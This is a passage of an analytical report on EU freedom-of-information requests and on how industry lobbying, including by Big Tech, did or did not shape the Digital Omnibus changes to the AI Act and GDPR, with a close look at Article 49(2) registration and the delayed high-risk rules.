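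The narrowest request was the most successful. On 16 October 2025, Vranken asked DG CONNECT who had attended its five reality checks on the Digital Omnibus. On the day the reply was due, the department extended the deadline to 27 November, eight days after the Commission planned to publish the proposals. Vranken objected that a request for a few lists of organisations was hardly an exceptional case, and that the public needed to know whom the Commission had consulted before publication. DG CONNECT then sent a reply with four attachments, and Vranken thanked it for the speed.

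A much broader request took months. On 2 May 2025, Kenneth Haar of Corporate Europe Observatory asked for all lobby meetings, minutes and correspondence on implementation dialogues and the "stress testing" of EU law. *Stress testing and implementation dialogues*, the exchange Haar published, shows that the Commission first replied that it could not identify any matching document. It said it would close the case unless Haar explained the request within seven working days. Haar did, and about six weeks later the Commission asked which departments the request was aimed at. Haar then sent a list of 21 dialogues, and the Commission split the request among its departments.

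Some departments were forthcoming. The transport department, for example, sent a summary report of its dialogue on high-speed rail, its internal conclusions and the emails rail associations sent afterwards. Seven departments and agencies had not given a final answer after five months, so Haar filed a confirmatory application. DG CONNECT, the most important department for AI, replied about six months after the original request.

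In early August the justice department told Haar that it had no documents, although McGrath had held the GDPR dialogue on 16 July. The department may have searched only for documents that existed when it registered the request in May. Anyone who wants the papers of a particular event should therefore file after the event, give its name and date, and write to the department that ran it.

The third request concerned the GPAI Code. In December 2025 the researcher Mateus Carvalho asked for the lists of participants, meeting summaries and documents describing the consultants' tasks. DG CONNECT missed even its extended deadline. On 10 February 2026, after about 39 working days by Carvalho's count, it proposed limiting the request to 15 documents. Carvalho answered that neither EU legislation nor case law sets such a limit, and that the Commission habitually asked for one. The research department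 had offered Haar about 25 documents the previous September. These two cases show that a broad request is likely to end in bargaining, though they don't prove that the Commission has become stricter.

DG CONNECT's proposal was still useful because it showed what the department held, including a list of participating organisations, workshop minutes in five documents, and almost 1,000 feedback forms on the three drafts. Carvalho asked for far more than 15 documents and eventually received 17 attachments. The workshop minutes are the most valuable item for checking the watchdogs' account of the drafting, which otherwise depends on what insiders remember.

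Requests rarely reveal who spoke for a company. The Commission withheld the names of Tony Blair Institute staff who had met a commissioner's cabinet. The Ombudsman then suggested that the Commission ask lobbyists for their consent when someone requests their names. The Commission refused in July 2025, saying this would be incompatible with its new rules on meetings. It still considers each case individually for meetings before 2025.

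### When the minutes are missing

A reply that no minutes exist may be wrong. In 2023 a journalist requested documents on more than 100 high-level meetings, then complained to the European Ombudsman that the Commission had produced no minutes for 15 of them. The Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's record keeping in relation to meetings* (November 2024) reports that minutes existed for six of the 15. The Commission had already released three of these sets. It found the other three, from meetings with Volkswagen and the European car makers' association, only while preparing its answer to the Ombudsman, after it had handled both the original requests and the journalist's appeals.

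Two of the 15 meetings had never taken place, although the journalist had found them in the Transparency Register. A count based on the records may therefore include meetings that never happened.

That left seven real meetings without minutes. The European Commission argued that taking minutes was then only an internal recommendation. It said that the preparatory papers for some of these meetings already covered what was discussed, and that in others the lobbyists had only presented positions set out in other documents. The Ombudsman found this credible and closed the case after the journalist did not respond to two invitations to comment.

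Now that minutes are compulsory, the Commission can no longer rely on these arguments. Evidence of problems under the new rules is still patchy and consists mainly of individual cases, such as the out-of-date lists that Euronews found and the very short minutes that Hoedeman challenged. Where minutes are missing or this short, judging by the Commission's 2024 defence, researchers could instead request the briefing written before the meeting and any papers the lobbyist handed over.

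## How to judge whether access became influence

A meeting count measures how often lobbyists and officials talked. Showing influence also requires knowing what the lobbyists asked for, whether the rules moved in that direction, and whether they would have moved anyway. A high count can even mean that a company is in trouble, because a company facing an unwelcome law has good reason to ask for more meetings. WWF had more meetings than any company in the Financial Times count, in a period when the EU was cutting back its corporate sustainability rules. Officials also choose whom to meet. If they prefer people who already agree with them, the groups they meet most will tend to get favourable rules even when the meetings change nobody's mind.

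In January 2026, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl tried to assess influence more directly by comparing texts. *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026) compares eight changes in the Digital Omnibus with papers in which industry had asked for something similar. Five of the changes concern data protection and online tracking, and three concern the AI Act.

### How the comparison works

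For each change, the watchdogs print the Commission's proposed wording, explain what they think it would do, and quote the lobby papers. Many of these papers are responses to the Commission's public consultation or entries in the German parliament's lobby register, so readers can check the quotations. Others are letters and papers that Corporate Europe Observatory put online itself.

The Good Lobby (2026) counted seven of the eight changes as closely aligned with the positions of big technology companies and their associations, a total the watchdogs do not give. The exception is presumably the change on automated decisions, because the watchdogs write that lobbying by insurers seems to have been decisive there.

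Some Commission proposals match lobbying requests much more closely than others. The AI Act allowed companies to use sensitive data to detect bias only in high-risk systems. Google asked the EU to extend this permission to all AI systems and general-purpose models, and the Commission proposed exactly that. Google also wanted companies to be able to refuse people's requests to see the data held about them if this took "disproportionate effort". The Commission instead proposed letting companies refuse people who abuse this right for purposes other than protecting their data. Both versions weaken the right, but the grounds for refusal differ.

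According to the analysis, Meta had met far-right members of the European Parliament (MEPs) 38 times in the current term, compared with once in the previous one. Much of that increase may come from the Parliament's wider rules on publishing meetings, and there are also more far-right MEPs to meet.

### Registering systems judged not to be high-risk

The AI Act imposes strict rules on AI used in listed areas such as recruitment. Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a system in one of these areas if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does preparatory work. Article 49(2) still requires the provider to register the system in an EU database. The watchdogs see this requirement as a way to compensate for letting companies assess their own systems.

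The trade association DigitalEurope, in its *Digital simplification package* (2025), asked the Commission to abolish all registration of AI systems, along with the EU and national databases. It argued that registration wrongly suggested an exempted system was high-risk, and that the database would help malicious actors find sensitive uses of AI. DOT Europe asked only for an end to the registration of exempted systems, as did the European AI Forum, which represents European AI companies, in its *Digital Omnibus Simplification Package* (2025). In its October 2025 consultation response, CCIA Europe (2025) wanted more systems to be able to use Article 49(2) and did not ask for its removal.

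On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed deleting Article 49(2). Its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) called the duty to register exempted systems a "disproportionate compliance burden". The watchdogs describe the proposal as "completely in line" with both DigitalEurope and DOT Europe, but it gave DigitalEurope only part of what it wanted, because high-risk systems would have stayed in the database. The watchdogs also go too far in writing that it would remove "any possibility of public oversight". The public would have lost its list of exempted systems, but providers would still have had to document their assessments and show them to national authorities on request.

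The digital rights network EDRi published a letter in *AI Omnibus* urging lawmakers to reject the deletion, and the Parliament and the Council restored the registration duty in their provisional deal of May 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal*. The final law, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), describes registration as "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". It only shortens the form, so providers no longer have to summarise their grounds for exempting a system or list the countries where it is available. The law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

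The final law matches EDRi's letter almost as closely as the Commission's proposal matched DOT Europe's request. Neither match alone proves that the group influenced the text.

### Delaying the high-risk rules

The AI Act's high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026 in the areas the Act lists, and a year later for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. DigitalEurope wanted each requirement to start only 12 months after the relevant technical standard came out. CCIA Europe called a delay "the first priority" and asked for at least 12 months after guidance, codes of practice or standards became available. AmCham EU, which represents American companies, also asked for 12 months after the standards came out. Meta wanted the EU to pause the Act's implementation and enforcement while reforming it.

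The Commission proposed linking the rules' start date to the availability of standards and other support. In the listed areas, the rules would apply six months after the Commission confirmed that enough support was available, or by 2 December 2027 at the latest, a delay of at most 16 months. For products, they would apply 12 months after that confirmation, or by 2 August 2028 at the latest, a delay of at most 12 months.

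The proposal included the mechanism industry had asked for, but on less generous terms, because it set a final deadline and allowed guidelines to substitute for missing standards. CCIA Europe (2025) complained that companies might have only six to 12 months to comply.

The adopted law drops the link to standards and makes the Commission's two latest dates the start dates. Industry therefore got the longest delay the Commission had proposed, but no guarantee that the standards would be ready in time. In June 2025 DigitalEurope cited internal estimates from the group drafting the standards, suggesting that the full set might not be available before December 2026. If the standards arrived then, a December 2027 start would give companies the 12 months they had asked for.

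Late standards are also the main rival explanation for the delay. The Parliament and the Council cite them in the law, together with delays in setting up national authorities. Industry and the Commission may simply have responded to the same problem. But the Commission had another option, because the AI Act lets it write its own "common specifications" when standards are late. Companies also have some control over the timing, since DigitalEurope itself calls timely standards a shared responsibility of industry and the Commission.

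Agence Europe's *EDRi, BEUC and over 40 associations urge European Commission not to simplify* reports that 43 associations asked the Commission in July 2025 not to delay or reopen the Act. They lost on both points. Business got the delay it wanted over civil society's objections, but civil society largely prevailed over business on registration.

### Selection and failed requests

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl do not explain how they chose the eight changes. The Commission's AI proposal alone contained 33 numbered amendments to the AI Act, many of them technical. If the watchdogs picked changes because they resembled lobby papers, a high match rate was guaranteed, so "seven of eight" cannot be used as Big Tech's success rate.

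For example, they left out the new relief for mid-sized companies, which does little for Google or Microsoft. But they also left out a change that would have helped their case. The Commission proposed ending companies' duty to ensure that their staff understand AI, and CCIA Europe (2026) welcomed the more flexible approach.

The watchdogs do not count failed requests either, but DigitalEurope's June 2025 paper allows a rough count. The table compares the nine requests under the paper's first four headings with the Commission's AI proposal.

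| DigitalEurope's request | Result in the Commission's proposal |
|---|---|
| Regulate AI in products through sectoral laws | Not met |
| Delay high-risk rules until 12 months after standards | Partly met |
| End the Commission's power to write common specifications | Not met |
| Exempt AI already on the market unless its design changes significantly | Partly met: six more months for existing generative AI to mark its output |
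| Abolish registration | Partly met |
| Replace fundamental rights assessments with data protection ones | Not met |
| Drop the Commission's template for monitoring plans | Met |
| Deny authorities access to source code | Not met |
| Stop member states adding obligations | Not met |

The Commission met one request in full and three in part. In February 2026 DigitalEurope was still asking for sectoral rules and a stronger exemption for existing systems, in *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026). The final law later met part of the request for sectoral rules by moving machinery to them.

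Counting the requests DigitalEurope lost makes its record look quite different, but it does not show that the group had little influence. The delay probably matters more to its members than several of the lost requests combined, and lobbyists often ask for more than they expect to get.

CCIA Europe's losses are a better measure of Big Tech's own influence than the delay, which many other companies also wanted. The association complained that the Commission had not raised the computing threshold above which a model counts as a "systemic risk", or fixed wording that applies EU copyright rules abroad. Both points mainly concern developers of large models. Together, the delay and these losses suggest that business as a whole had more influence on the AI Act than Big Tech did on its own, although Google got what it wanted on sensitive data.

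### Who else wanted the changes

European companies wanted several of the same things as Big Tech. The European AI Forum said in *Digital Omnibus strengthens European AI companies* that the Commission had included many of the Forum's proposals, among them the delay and easier registration. Two telecoms associations, GSMA and Connect Europe, welcomed the plan to stop registering exempted systems. A comparison that quotes only Big Tech and its associations cannot show whose request the Commission followed.

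Insurance Europe had asked the EU to treat the GDPR's restriction on automated decisions as a right people can invoke rather than a general ban. The watchdogs quote this request and attribute the change to insurers, but argue that Big Tech will benefit too.

They also acknowledge that the German government pressed for limits on people's access to their data. They believe Big Tech was behind the idea, and they cite a paper dated 16 August 2025 that Google sent to the government. To support that claim, they would need to show that the government had not yet settled its position when the paper arrived.

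A lobbyist who asks for something a court has recently decided may get it without having persuaded anyone. For example, DigitalEurope asked the Commission to clarify that data with names replaced by codes is not personal data for a recipient who cannot reasonably identify anyone. The Commission proposed a similar rule, but says it builds on case law, including a September 2025 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice.

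### What the Commission and the companies replied

A spokesperson quoted in The Brussels Times' *US tech giants allying with European far-right to strip back EU rules* said the Commission "firmly rejects" the watchdogs' allegations and that civil society, small companies and academics had "equal opportunity to provide input". That is true of the open consultations, which anyone could answer, but not of the invitation-only reality checks.

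Renate Nikolay, a senior official in the Commission's digital department, told MEPs on 26 January 2026 that simplification "has nothing to do with US lobbying" and that the agenda predated the current US administration. Nikolay traced the agenda to European businesses' complaints and to reports by two former Italian prime ministers, Enrico Letta on the single market and Mario Draghi on competitiveness. Markeviciute's *€500 billion-worth European data economy troubles continue*, which favours the reform, quotes the reply at length.

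This is a reasonable account of where the agenda came from, but it does not explain why the Commission chose particular changes, such as deleting Article 49(2), once it had decided to simplify. It also confirms that business complaints drove the agenda, though they came from European companies rather than American ones.

The European Commission defended the delay in a written reply to the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, issued under Commissioner Virkkunen's portfolio. The reply, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), says the extension was meant to align the rules with the availability of standards and had to remain "clearly limited in time". It does not mention lobbying.

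Few of the companies answered the January analysis. The Business and Human Rights Centre invited Google, Meta, Microsoft, CCIA, DigitalEurope, DOT Europe, the Information Technology Industry Council and Insurance Europe to respond, and *EU: NGOs accuse technology companies and associations* lists no response from Google, Meta or Microsoft. CCIA Europe told The Brussels Times that it supported Letta's and Draghi's recommendations to simplify EU technology rules, and denied that its meetings with far-right MEPs had increased.

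The Centre also collected replies to Corporate Europe Observatory's February 2026 report on lobbying against the planned Digital Fairness Act. Apple, Snap, TikTok, DigitalEurope and five other associations rejected that report's claims. Google, Meta, Spotify, BusinessEurope, DOT Europe and Consumer Choice Center Europe did not respond, and CCIA declined to comment. The Centre did not ask Apple, Snap or TikTok about the January analysis, so their rejections are not denials of influence over the Digital Omnibus. It asked DigitalEurope about both reports but describes it as rejecting only the February one.

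### What stronger evidence would look like

Dated drafts would help most. Suppose an early draft of the Omnibus kept Article 49(2), the minutes of a later meeting recorded a company asking for its deletion, and the next draft deleted it. That sequence would be much better evidence of influence than a resemblance between a lobby paper and the published proposal, especially if the new text repeated unusual wording from the company. Researchers could compare drafts this way for the GPAI Code because it went through several. For the Omnibus, they would have to request the Commission's internal drafts.

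Dates can also rule out an explanation. The Commission's last call for evidence closed on 14 October 2025, 36 days before it published the proposals. A paper submitted in October cannot explain a clause already in a September draft, though the same company may have made the request at an earlier meeting. DigitalEurope's paper of 4 June is more useful evidence because the Commission had time to act on it.

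An impact assessment could have shown which alternatives the Commission considered and why it rejected them. The Commission did not produce one for the AI proposal, saying there were no policy options it could "meaningfully" test and compare. There was an alternative to deletion for registration, at least, since the Parliament and the Council later chose a shorter form.

Even a complete file on the Omnibus would cover only one package of laws. To find out whether meetings themselves make lobbyists more successful, a researcher would have to follow many proposals and record what each organisation wanted before the Commission drafted them. The researcher would then compare how successful organisations with many meetings and those with few had been, counting failed requests as well as successful ones. The comparison would also have to account for lobbying budgets, public support and how far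 officials already agreed with each organisation.
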